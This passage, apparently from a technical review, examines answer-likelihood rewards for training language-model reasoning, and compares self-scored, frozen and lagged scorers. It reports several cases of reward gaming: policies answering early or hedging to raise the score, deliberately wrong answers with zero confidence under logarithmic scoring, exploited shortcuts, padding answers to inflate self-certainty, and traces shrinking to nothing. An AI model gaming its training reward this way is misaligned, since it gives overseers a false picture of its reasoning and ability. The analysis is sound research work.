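Search results can contain the answer too, which makes a guess much safer and can raise the score before the agent has drawn any conclusion. In Dou's experiments, traces had an average total gain of 4.06 when the final answer was correct and 2.10 when it was wrong. Useful documents can produce a gain even if the agent misreads them. Dou's formula scores only the question and the documents, so the agent can't raise its reward by writing a guess. Liang and colleagues also score the agent's query and its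 refinement of the retrieved documents, so some of the answer's words may come from the agent.

Multiple-choice questions make lucky guesses common. With four options, a group of eight random guesses has a 90% chance of including a correct one. If only 1% of guesses were right, as might happen on an open-ended question, the chance would be 8%. Guessing at random would still lose on average under a log-probability reward, but most groups of multiple-choice guesses would contain a correct one for training to reinforce.

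Listing several candidates is less risky than making one firm guess. In the table, a list of three lowers the log-probability by 0.23, while a firm guess lowers it by 1.55. A list can even raise the log-probability if the answer starts out unlikely. For example, suppose the answer's probability starts at 0.05, and a list of four names includes the answer 80% of the time. If the probability becomes 0.22 when the answer is on the list and 0.01 when it isn't, the average log-probability rises from −3.00 to −2.13. Narrowing a question down to four good candidates is often useful reasoning, so this reward may be deserved.

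Some details of the reward can also favour guessing. RLPR, for example, counts any drop below the no-reasoning score as zero. For a one-token answer that starts with a probability of 0.30, a correct guess would earn 0.65 and a wrong one would earn 0 instead of −0.28. Guessing would earn about 0.20 on average, while a trace that left the probability unchanged would earn nothing.

Discounting favours early gains. In Chen and colleagues' general formula, each turn's credit includes later rewards at a reduced rate. With a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, the first turn gets a credit of 2.8 for a gain of 2.8 in that turn, but only 1.84 for the same gain in the fifth turn. A policy could therefore get more credit for its first turn by guessing correctly there than by preparing for a later derivation. Without discounting, the first turn gets 2.8 in both cases.

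Under self-scoring, the probabilities after right and wrong guesses also change during training. If the policy learns to treat its early guesses as tentative, the penalty for guessing falls from 1.55 to 0.19 in the table's example. A frozen scorer would keep assigning the same probabilities after the same guess.

### The answer-first rate

Two studies from 2026 measured how much models rely on a known answer, but both examined reasoning that a model wrote while it could see the answer. Self-scored training differs because the policy has to guess the answer.

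In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues studied *distillation*, training a model on reasoning that it or another model has already written. They had Qwen3-8B solve 935 mathematics problems with two prompts. One prompt gave only the problem, while the other also gave the answer and asked for reasoning that reached it. They kept only solutions with correct final answers and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on the solutions from each prompt.

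The *answer-first rate* is the share of solutions that state the correct answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. It was 47.4% when the model was given the answer and 26.6% when it wasn't. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on solutions written with the answer scored 78.9% on the MATH-500 test, while the copy trained on solutions written without it scored 95.1%. The first copy had also learned to answer early. Its answer-first rate on the test was 48.7%, compared with 36.5% for the second, although neither was given the answers.

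Lee and colleagues then tested whether the early answers themselves lowered accuracy. Training on just the 438 answer-first solutions from the answer-visible set gave 64.2% accuracy, while training on the other 497 gave 86.2%. When they deleted the line that first stated the answer from each of the 438 solutions, typically about 1.4% of the text, accuracy rose to 88.8%. This is strong evidence that stating the answer early causes much of the harm in this kind of training.

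When the prompt still showed the answer but told the model to derive it first, the answer-first rate fell to 36.0% and the trained model scored 90.7%.

The solutions written without the answer are the more relevant comparison for self-scored training, and over a quarter of them were also answer-first. Some problems seem to lead to early answers. On the problems behind the 438 answer-first solutions, 48.9% of the solutions written without the answer also stated an answer early, yet training on them gave 94.0%. An early answer can be a quick first attempt that the rest of the reasoning checks. A likelihood reward could still make unsupported guesses more common, but a high answer-first rate alone wouldn't prove this.

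### Probabilistic anchoring

The February study, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, treats a large likelihood gain as a symptom of leakage. *Post-hoc rationalisation* means building an argument for an answer that is already fixed. One of their measures of it is *probabilistic anchoring*, the fraction of the answer's initial improbability that the trace removes:

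anchoring = [ℓ(answer | question, trace) − ℓ(answer | question)] / [−ℓ(answer | question)]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token, and the result is limited to between 0 and 1. The numerator is the total step gain. In the Danube example, the trace scores 2.9 / 3.0, or 0.97. A likelihood reward would score this as excellent reasoning, but a high anchoring score could mean the trace simply gives the answer away.

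Peng and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write reasoning for user questions paired with long reference replies. When the model couldn't see the reply, its reasoning reduced the reply's initial improbability by an average of only 0.26%. The reduction was about 5.8% when the model saw the reply and was given an ordinary prompt. Telling it not to reveal the reply until the end made little difference. The reduction fell to about 4.6% when the model was told to first write an abstract outline, with steps like "calculate the ratio".

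A control shows that copied words can easily inflate the measure. The team took traces written without the reply, added neutral filler, and then appended terms from the reply as an unordered set containing no argument. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised anchoring to the top of their display scale, as did using the whole reply as the trace.

They also used a larger model to write training data with the same prompts. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 56.3 on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended replies, when trained on the outline-guided traces, and 50.8 when trained on the ordinary answer-visible traces. Its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 70.0 before training to 40.0 with the outline-guided traces and 33.3 with the ordinary ones. A likelihood reward would have ranked the ordinary traces higher, even though they made worse training data.

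But a long reply is only one of many good ones, so honest reasoning shouldn't be expected to predict its exact wording. If the answer is a single word, a good derivation should make it very likely. Probabilistic anchoring therefore can't distinguish a derivation from a leak without an estimate of how much honest reasoning should raise the answer's likelihood. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) penalizes a sharp rise in the answer's predictability as leakage, and the threshold for that penalty is hard to set for the same reason.

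The timing of a gain isn't conclusive either. The outline-guided traces had raised the reply's probability more than the ordinary ones a quarter of the way through, but less by the end.

Both studies apply most directly to P2S, whose policy sees the reference answer while writing the solutions that it later uses for scoring.

### Early answers in reinforcement learning

None of the studies of answer-likelihood rewards reviewed here reports directly observing the policy learn to state answers early. *NOVER* describes reward failures, but they involve overlong reasoning and collapse to a topic keyword.

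The closest hint of early guessing comes from Zhao and colleagues' tests of IGPO. With an untuned 7-billion-parameter base model, the IGPO agent searched once per question and averaged 29.7% accuracy, while an agent trained with only a final-answer reward searched about twice and averaged 45.5%. The IGPO agent may have learned to settle on an answer too soon, but Zhao and colleagues blame noisy scores from the weak base model, and they don't report where answers appeared in the traces. With the newer Qwen3-8B and its usual tool-call format, IGPO searched about three times per question, more than any of the three methods the researchers compared it with.

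Shortcuts learned from other rewards can produce an early rise in the reference answer's likelihood. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, trained models with a pass/fail reward on mathematics problems whose question numbers were secretly the answers. They measured the reference answer's log-likelihood at successive points in each trace. This likelihood tended to be high early in traces that used the shortcut, and a score based on the early rise ranked a trace that used the shortcut above one that did not 94.7% of the time.

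The same measure failed when the checker also accepted any multiple of 5, because the shortcut then led away from the reference answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) also found that models exploiting a flaw could give the rewarded answer early. Neither experiment used a likelihood reward, so they illustrate early shortcuts but are not evidence that such rewards cause them.

Rewards that depend on how much the reasoning affects the answer can also lead models to skip the derivation. *CRoS* (2026) tested two such rewards, which remove part of the reasoning and measure how the final answer changes. Models trained with them averaged 350 and 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 under an ordinary final-answer reward, and their reasoning often never derived the answer.

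## Higher answer probability with unchanged accuracy or vanishing reasoning

An answer-likelihood reward can rise even if the trace never leaks the answer. The policy can hedge, giving the reference answer some probability even when it gives another answer more. It can also stop reasoning, if the scorer predicts the reference answer better without a trace. The best evidence on both comes from a comparison of likelihood rewards that Kwiatkowski and colleagues published in February 2026.

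### The Meta comparison

The team trained two instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on four datasets. MATH and DeepScaleR contain mathematics problems with short answers, and have about 7,000 and 39,000 training problems respectively. NuminaProof contains theorems with full proofs, and Alpaca contains general instructions with mostly long replies. The last two have about 50,000 training examples each.

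Five of the rewards depend on the probability that the current policy assigns to the reference answer: the probability of the whole answer (as in VeriFree), the mean token probability (as in RLPR), the log-probability, the log-probability per token, and JEPO's group version. The two baselines were ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a sampled answer if it exactly matches the reference, and supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers with no reasoning trace.

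On the mathematics datasets, the team measured *greedy* accuracy, where the model always picks the most likely token, and *sampled* accuracy, where it draws tokens according to their probabilities. They also measured the perplexity of the reference answer after a trace, where lower is better.

### Similar accuracy, very different likelihood

The table compares the exact-match reward with the log-probability reward, using 32 traces per question and averaging two runs. Accuracies are percentages.

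| Model and dataset | Greedy: match | Greedy: log-prob. | Sampled: match | Sampled: log-prob. | Perplexity: match | Perplexity: log-prob. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 | 43.3 | 41.4 | 34.7 | 13.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 | 56.8 | 55.4 | 44.2 | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 | 32.4 | 28.5 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 2.3 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 | 37.9 | 38.6 | 25.8 | 34.9 | 1.8 |

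Greedy accuracy was about the same for both rewards, except for Llama on DeepScaleR, where the log-probability reward did better. The log-probability reward reduced perplexity by a factor of 5 to 19, but it also lowered sampled accuracy by 7 to 13 points.

Likelihood and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Before training, Qwen solved 14.0% of the DeepScaleR problems and had a perplexity of 13.1. The exact-match reward raised its greedy accuracy to 38.3% but worsened its perplexity to 34.9. For Llama on MATH, fine-tuning without a trace lowered perplexity from 67.3 to 2.6, far better than under the exact-match reward, but greedy accuracy also fell slightly, from 17.1% to 14.4%.

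That fine-tuning run gives a rough idea of how much a likelihood reward may rise without better reasoning. Llama's average log-probability per token on MATH started at −4.21. The log-probability reward raised it to −0.79, and fine-tuning with no reasoning raised it to −0.97, which is 95% of the same improvement. For the other three pairs of model and dataset, the figure is between 86% and 96%. The last few percent of the improvement came with three times the accuracy. The comparison shows that a policy could collect most of the available reward while getting no better at mathematics, though it doesn't properly separate the trace's contribution from the scorer's, because the two models learned in different ways.

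### How hedging earns reward

Suppose a trace has narrowed a question down to three candidate answers. On questions like this, the first candidate is right 40% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time. One policy puts nearly all its probability on the first candidate, and another assigns the three candidates 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Policy | Probabilities | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Average log-probability | Perplexity |
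|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 40% | 40% | −2.77 | 16.0 |
| Spread | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 40% | 34% | −1.09 | 3.0 |

These invented numbers reproduce the pattern in the Meta results fairly closely. Both policies rank the same answer first, so their greedy accuracy is the same. The spread policy has lower sampled accuracy because it often samples its second- or third-ranked answer. It still gets a much better log-probability, because the sharp policy is penalised heavily whenever it is wrong. A plain probability reward favours the sharp policy, because the average reward equals sampled accuracy. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tentatively offer the same explanation, that models trained on log-probabilities smooth out their predictions and so are not confident when they are wrong.

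The logarithm also gives more weight to gains on hard questions. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), standard reinforcement learning maximises the average chance of a correct answer, while maximum likelihood maximises the average logarithm of that chance. Going from 1% to 2% on a hard question therefore counts as much as going from 40% to 80% on an easier one, so a policy can gain a lot of reward on questions it still nearly always gets wrong. Within a trace, a step that only makes the policy less sure of a wrong answer can also have a large step gain, even though it derives nothing.

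Hedging is often a real improvement. The spread policy gives 0.40 to an answer that is right 40% of the time, so an application could use that number to decide when to consult a person or try the second candidate. The sharp policy's 0.98 would be misleading. Greedy decoding also easily avoids the loss in sampled accuracy. However, perplexity measures calibration only indirectly, and it can also fall because the policy has learned the wording of a dataset's answers.

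Likelihood and accuracy can also diverge because a correct answer can be written in more than one way. When Tang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on a broader set of mathematics questions, a reward from an automatic checker raised test accuracy but not the likelihood of the reference answers. They point out that the checker accepts many equivalent forms, so the total probability of a correct answer can rise while the probability of the one form in the dataset does not. This can't explain the Meta results, where only an exact match counted as correct, so the difference in sharpness is the more likely cause there.

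### Logarithmic and Brier scores for stated confidence

Logarithmic scores can fail much worse if the model chooses which claim its confidence refers to. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write an answer and then its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for a poorly chosen confidence.

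The *Brier score* penalizes a stated confidence q by (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The *logarithmic score* penalizes it by −log q if the answer is correct and −log(1 − q) if it is wrong. Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that the average penalty is smallest when q equals the true chance of being right.

The two scores encourage different answers. If the model reports its true chance p of being correct, the average reward is p² with the Brier score and p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) with the logarithmic score.

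| Chance that the answer is right | Average reward, Brier | Average reward, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A better answer always earns more under the Brier score, but under the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns more than an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus for correct answers prevents this for any bounded score. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so no finite bonus is enough.

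In one toy experiment, the model saw up to five random draws from five options and predicted the next draw. If it was very unsure, it could answer −1 with zero confidence instead. The model trained with the logarithmic score soon answered −1 almost every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but got no answers right. The model trained with the Brier score made real predictions and got 34.4% of them right.

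This gaming did not occur on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy was 59.5% with the logarithmic score, 62.1% with the Brier score and 63.0% with a reward based only on correctness. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.07 with the logarithmic score, 0.03 with the Brier score and 0.37 with the correctness reward. Damani and colleagues suggest that gaming depends on the data and the size of the model. The toy prompt also described how to game the reward, which a model trained on HotpotQA would have had to discover.

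A bounded score can still be gamed if correct answers get no extra reward. A model already trained for accuracy, then trained further with only the Brier penalty, ended up giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its HotpotQA accuracy fell to zero.

An answer-likelihood reward doesn't allow this trick. In the confidence experiments, the model picks its own answer, so it can pick one that is sure to be wrong and correctly report no confidence in it. With an answer-likelihood reward, the reference answer is fixed in advance and giving it zero probability earns the worst possible log-probability, so the policy can gain only by making that answer more likely. The confidence experiments also involve no self-scoring, because the model writes its confidence as text and a program checks the answer. But both settings penalize confident errors severely, which rewards hedging.

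One of their baselines is closer to the likelihood rewards. It estimates the confidence of a model trained only for correctness by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in the model's own answer. This estimate ranked right answers above wrong ones well but was far too high overall, differing from actual accuracy by 0.36 on average. They explain that the model usually commits to an answer in its reasoning, which inflates the probability of the answer that follows.

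### Traces that shrink to almost nothing

Most of the likelihood rewards in the Meta comparison removed the reasoning on the long-answer datasets. The first five columns of numbers are average trace lengths in tokens, including about 5 tokens of formatting that are present even when the trace is empty.

| Model and dataset | Untrained | Log-prob. | Mean token prob. | Whole-answer prob. | JEPO | Perplexity: log-prob. | Perplexity: fine-tuning |
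|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 474 | 9 | 9 | 470 | 34 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 226 | 5 | 10 | 225 | 14 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134 | 14 | 9 | 59 | 15 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84 | 17 | 15 | 17 | 17 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

With the log-probability reward, training in effect became fine-tuning without a trace and matched its perplexity. The few remaining trace tokens had no visible influence. Averaging the reference proof's probability over 32 traces instead of one left Llama's score unchanged at −1.1124, while on MATH the same averaging improved it from −0.79 to −0.68. With whole-answer probability as the reward, traces stayed long on proofs only because the model learned nothing there, and on Alpaca they shrank too.

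On mathematics problems with short answers, models trained with log-probability rewards wrote shorter traces at first, but the lengths later recovered. Llama's traces on MATH averaged 299 tokens at the end of training, down from 327 before it, and in the other three cases the traces ended up longer than before training. Traces did not shrink and recover in this way with the exact-match and whole-answer probability rewards.

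Kwiatkowski and colleagues looked for the cause in the untrained Llama model. They had it write 1,000 traces for each of 100 questions and correlated trace length with the reference answer's log-probability. For a given question, the log-probability tended to be lower after longer traces, on both MATH and NuminaProof. Pooling the traces for all the proofs makes the correlation slightly positive, but the training algorithm compares traces only within a question, so the negative correlation drives the updates. With plain probability on MATH, the within-question correlation was slightly positive, which fits the absence of a dip.

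The untrained model also assigned the answer a higher probability directly after the question than after its own reasoning trace. The step gains for its reasoning therefore summed to a negative number, and the policy could increase its total reward by writing less.

Part of the negative correlation may be unrelated to likelihood. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem and found that shorter ones were correct more often, even among responses to the same problem. It attributes this to bad starts, which lead to long responses that rarely reach the correct answer. Short traces would then score well because they avoided a bad start, and shortening a long trace wouldn't improve it.

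None of this explains why the traces came back on short-answer problems and not on proofs. The Meta team say they have no complete explanation, but offer two hypotheses. The first is that long traces take more training to become useful, because it is harder to tell which of their many tokens helped. They note that this doesn't account for the difference between log-probability and probability rewards. The second is that a model can work things out internally while writing a long answer, but needs a written trace when the answer is only a few tokens. They propose testing this on datasets with answers of intermediate length.

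The collapse is at least possible in theory, as the proof in *RLP* showed for log-probability rewards. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) finds a similar problem in models that choose a hidden strategy variable before generating a response. A standard likelihood objective can reach its optimum while the model ignores the variable, and training easily ends up there because the starting model already ignores it.

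### Attempts to keep the reasoning

The Meta team tried three remedies on the long-answer datasets. The first was a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the initial model. The second penalized each token by which a trace fell short of a minimum length, which they varied from 100 to 500 tokens. They set this penalty to roughly cancel the reward the policy had gained by shortening its traces, but it depended only on the number of tokens, not on whether they contained any reasoning. Both remedies kept the traces long but made the reference answers less likely than with no remedy.

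The third remedy was a *warm start*. Before reinforcement learning, the initial Llama model wrote traces for the proofs and was then fine-tuned to produce the reference proof after each trace, without being trained on the trace. This was meant to get the model used to having a trace before its answer. The traces still shortened during reinforcement learning but settled at about 100 to 200 tokens, so unfamiliarity with traces was probably part of the problem. The final likelihood only matched that of plain fine-tuning.

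Tang and colleagues got a better result on proofs. Models trained with JEPO gave held-out reference proofs a higher likelihood than fine-tuned models did, at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The Meta team point out that those runs were about ten times longer, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, so learning useful traces for proofs may need much more training. But the advantage could also arise without good reasoning, because JEPO trains the model to give each proof after many different traces, and that variety could itself help the model generalise.

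Changing how the reward combines token probabilities may be an easier remedy. In *Native Reasoning Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on 200,000 general questions and answers. When they used their version of RLPR's mean token probability as the reward, the reasoning traces quickly became short and repetitive, and a judge model rated them poorly. The researchers attribute this to easy tokens in the answer dominating a plain average.

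Suppose an answer has nine easy tokens with probability 0.95 and one hard token with probability 0.05, for a mean of 0.86. A trace that raises the hard token to 0.50 but lowers the easy ones to 0.90 leaves the mean at 0.86, so the policy gets no additional reward for improving on the hard token. The best of the paper's alternatives weights each token by the negative log of its probability without a trace. Here, the weighted sum of the probabilities rises from 0.59 to 1.91.

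With those weights, the traces stayed long and the judge's ratings did not decline. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.2 over nine benchmarks, compared with 50.8 when the reward was the mean token probability and 46.0 with fine-tuning. The policy scored itself in all the reinforcement learning runs, so self-scoring alone doesn't make reasoning disappear. At this size, the mean token probability reward beat fine-tuning by 4.8 points despite producing poor traces.

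### How much of this is due to self-scoring

Reasoning can vanish even without a likelihood reward. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a model trained on subjective tasks with ordinary rewards for correct labels. The model did at least as well guessing the label directly as it did reasoning first, and after about 70 updates its reasoning began to shrink towards zero length. The common factor seems to be that reasoning doesn't help at the start of training, so any reward that reflects this will discourage it.

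The Meta comparison can't isolate the effect of self-scoring, because none of its runs used a frozen, lagged or separate scorer. But a frozen scorer would probably have pushed the policy towards shorter traces in the same way at first, because it is a copy of the initial model, and the team measured the preference for short traces in that model before any update.

The later effects are harder to guess. A self-scoring policy can learn to make better use of its own traces, which may be why they grew longer again on the mathematics problems. Without that learning, a frozen scorer might keep penalising long traces after they had become useful to the policy.

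## Frozen and lagged copies of the policy as scorers

A frozen scorer removes both scorer shift and the answer term in the gradient, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing something different. The frozen copy often takes no extra memory, because many training programs already keep one to compute the KL penalty.

### What freezing doesn't fix

Stating an answer early in the trace shifts a frozen scorer's predictions as much as it would have shifted the policy's at the start of training, so a lucky guess still raises the score.

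The copy's scoring errors also persist throughout training. Suppose it adds 0.5 to the score of any trace that ends in a confident summary, right or wrong. Training will make such summaries more common, and the copy will still add the bonus thousands of updates later. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) shows how quickly a policy can learn to exploit such an error. Its models had no reference answers and were rewarded for *self-certainty*, a measure of a model's confidence in its own output. When a fixed copy of the base model computed the reward, the policy learned by about the 100th update to inflate its score by appending an extra, already solved problem to its answer. Training stayed stable when the evolving policy computed the reward instead.

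That trick probably wouldn't work on an answer-likelihood reward, because an unrelated solved problem does little to raise the probability the scorer assigns to the reference answer. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a fixed scorer is always safer.

A frozen scorer may also misjudge text unlike anything the starting model would have written. The policy might learn a shorthand that helps it reach the right answer but that the frozen copy can't interpret, so the copy would give good traces low scores. This would discourage a useful shorthand, but it would also favour reasoning that another model can follow.

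*EDIT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to grade exam answers. After each reasoning step, the software appends the opening of the final verdict and reads the probability of every possible mark. If the average mark under these probabilities is too far from the examiner's mark, the trace loses reward. A frozen copy of the policy computes the probabilities, because the policy could otherwise reduce the penalty by changing its own readout instead of grading better. Researchers can measure how far the policy has drifted from the frozen copy.

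After training, Wu and colleagues ran the frozen copy and the trained policy on 200 test traces and compared their probabilities for each mark. The average KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.026. It was 0.064 for a policy trained from the same start without the penalty, and the gap widened later in the trace. The frozen copy therefore still approximated the policy well after 500 steps. This doesn't show that freezing improved the grading, since no run used the live policy as the scorer, but the check takes little compute and other users of frozen scorers could copy it.

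### VR-CLI: a frozen scorer that also writes the output

An early method with a frozen scorer is VR-CLI (Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement), which Gurung and Lapata introduced in March 2025 for their novel-planning task. The policy reads a summary of the story so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about them and finishes with a detailed plan. The frozen copy sees the plan but not the reasoning before it, and scores the chapter that the author really wrote:

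improvement = [1 − PPL(chapter | story, plan) / PPL(chapter | story)] × 100

PPL is the perplexity per token. The scorer never changes, so the software can compute the perplexity without a plan once, before training starts.

The improvements are small. A fall in perplexity from 20 to 19.6 counts as 2%, which adds only 0.02 to the log-probability of each token. Over a chapter of 2,000 tokens, though, it adds up to about 40. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model's plans made the real chapter slightly less likely on average (−0.06%), so Gurung and Lapata set the first threshold very low:

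| Improvement in perplexity | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

As a side effect, the thresholds limit how much the policy can gain by exploiting a blind spot in the scorer, because the reward stops rising beyond 2%. They are also the reason that dividing by the no-plan perplexity affects training. *NOVER* proves that without thresholds, GRPO's normalisation would cancel this division, because every plan for a chapter shares the same baseline.

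Freezing the scorer suits this task unusually well because the frozen copy also writes the finished chapters, so the score measures how much a plan helps the model that will use it. In question answering, the trained policy normally writes the answer, so a frozen scorer measures how much the trace would help a different model.

Gurung and Lapata trained a planner on 22 recent books and asked people who work in creative writing to compare chapters written for four others. The estimated chance of preferring a chapter from the trained planner was 76.5% against one written without a plan, and 64.7% against one from an untrained planner. Each estimate rests on only 20 judgements. The improvement score also correlated with people's preferences (0.33 over 60 comparisons), so it reflects quality, but only weakly.

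The reward had a weakness that freezing could not fix. In a follow-up paper, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) report that the reward led to markedly repetitive traces, and they added a contrastive term that penalises generic plans. Presumably a plan vague enough to fit any chapter can still make the actual chapter slightly more predictable.

### CIGPO: a frozen scorer for documents

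Dou published CIGPO in July 2026, applying frozen scoring to step gains. The agent, an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, answers HotpotQA questions by choosing documents to read from a fixed pool, with at most three turns. The reward for turn t is

gₜ = log p₀(answer | question, e₁ … eₜ) − log p₀(answer | question, e₁ … eₜ₋₁)

where p₀ is the frozen copy and e₁ … eₜ are the documents read so far. The final turn earns its F1 score, or −2 if the output is malformed.

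Dou gives three reasons for freezing the scorer: the reward doesn't drift as the policy changes, the training program already uses the same copy for its KL penalty, and the gains are stable and reproducible. The third largely restates the first, and the second is about convenience. All are sensible, but Dou doesn't test them, because no run uses the current policy as its own scorer. Dou instead compares against GRPO trained only on the final answer.

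| Training step | CIGPO: F1 | CIGPO: exact match | CIGPO: malformed | GRPO: F1 | GRPO: malformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.429 | 0.000 | 31.5% | 0.430 | 21.1% |
| 100 | 0.432 | 0.242 | 4.4% | 0.033 | 90.5% |
| 150 | 0.471 | 0.217 | 6.6% | 0.000 | 100% |
| 200 | 0.518 | 0.150 | 12.3% | 0.000 | 100% |

CIGPO reached a final F1 of 0.518, compared with 0.430 for the best GRPO checkpoint. The two methods were level at step 50, and the gap opened only because GRPO collapsed. Dou's runs sampled only two traces per question. If both are malformed, both earn −2 and the policy learns nothing. If their rewards differ by any amount, the advantages are +1 and −1. Training with larger groups would be less likely to get stuck, since one well-formed trace among eight would still provide a signal.

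Step gains provided a training signal even when traces had the same final reward, because the gains usually still differed. Dou acknowledges that a simpler intermediate reward might have worked as well. With one run per method, the result is decent evidence that step rewards can stabilise training with very small groups, but it doesn't show whether the scorer should be frozen.

The fall in exact match from 0.242 to 0.150 is harder to explain. Malformed outputs became more common, but they account for little of it. Among well-formed outputs, exact match fell from about 0.25 to 0.17 while F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.59. Dou suggests that the F1 reward is too high for approximate answers. If the reference answer is "AMC Theatres", the answer "AMC Theatres owned by Wanda" contains both words plus three extra ones, so it gets an F1 of 0.57 and an exact match of zero. The step gains can't correct this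 because they depend on what the agent read, not on how it worded its answer.

The formula scores documents, not the agent's own reasoning, so the scored text doesn't move further out of distribution for the frozen copy as the policy changes. Dou's account of the implementation is less clear, because it doesn't state whether the software removes the reasoning from each turn's prompt before scoring it. Traces that end badly can also have high gains. Malformed traces had an average total gain of 2.97, compared with 2.10 for well-formed traces with wrong answers.

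### Frozen and live scorers in the same experiment

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* includes the direct comparison that CIGPO lacks. Its agent answers questions about financial tables. Some of the questions are ambiguous, and the agent can ask the user what they meant. GPT-4o plays the user, with instructions never to reveal any figures. The reward for a clarifying question is the log-probability of the reference answer given the whole conversation, minus its log-probability with the user's reply blanked out. The agent also gets a bonus for asking about ambiguous questions and a penalty for asking about clear ones.

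One run used a frozen model to compute the gain and another used the current policy, with all other settings the same. A third run removed the gain.

| Scorer for the gain | F1 | F1 when the agent asked | Asked if ambiguous | Asked if clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| No gain reward | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Current policy | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

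Training with the live scorer worked less well than training with the frozen one, and much less well than training with no scorer. It left the model's F1 only slightly above the 0.581 it had before reinforcement learning. If this result holds up, rewarding a self-scored gain can seriously harm training, at least for this task.

The paper's explanation is that the scores changed as the policy changed. That is possible, but the policy doesn't seem to have learned to inflate its own score. Inflation should have pushed the reward up while accuracy stalled, yet the average training reward rose only from 0.47 to 0.53 in the live run, compared with a rise from 0.62 to 0.78 in the frozen run. The live gains may have been too noisy to learn from, or the run may have failed by chance, since each setting had a single random seed. Scoring a fixed set of conversations with early and late versions of the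 policy would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

The experiment had no lagged scorer, and no study appears to have compared live, lagged and frozen scorers in training. The evidence on lagged scorers comes mainly from *NOVER*, which suggests the opposite of what the experiment found about freezing.

### How a lagged scorer follows the policy

*NOVER* starts with two identical copies of a pretrained model, one as the policy and one as the scorer. Training updates only the policy for the first 100 steps. The software then replaces each of the scorer's weights with a mixture:

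new scorer = 0.9 × old scorer + 0.1 × current policy

It does the same every 100 steps. Both models share base weights and differ only in an *adapter*, a set of added weights with about 0.4% as many parameters as the full model, so switching between them takes little compute. Computing the rewards takes about 5% of the training time.

Each update multiplies the share of the starting weights by 0.9, so after k updates the share is 0.9ᵏ. This falls to one half when k = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6, or about 660 steps.

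| Training steps | Updates to the scorer | Share of starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 90% |
| 300 | 3 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 35% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 12% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

The longest standard runs in *NOVER* last 5,000 steps, and by the end almost none of the starting weights remain in the scorer. Many runs stop earlier, and after 1,000 steps the starting weights still make up about a third of the scorer. If the policy changes at a steady rate, the scorer eventually lags 900 to 1,000 steps behind it.

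The delay depends on both how much of the old scorer the rule keeps and how often it updates. Keeping 0.99 of the old scorer would stretch the half-life to about 6,900 steps, so the scorer would be nearly frozen over a 5,000-step run. Keeping none of it and updating after every step would be self-scoring. A rollout snapshot like IG-Search's is close to self-scoring.

The delay slows the feedback from policy to scorer but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example of uneven scorer shift, trace 1, a plain one, began 0.4 ahead of trace 3, a confident one, but the shift raised confident traces by 0.6 more than plain ones. Trace 3 moves ahead immediately under a live scorer and never does under a frozen one. For a lagged scorer, suppose that the policy stops changing after this shift and that scores move in proportion to the weights. The scorer then absorbs a fraction 1 − 0.9ᵏ of the shift after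 k updates, and trace 3 overtakes trace 1 once that fraction passes two thirds, which takes 11 updates, or 1,100 steps.

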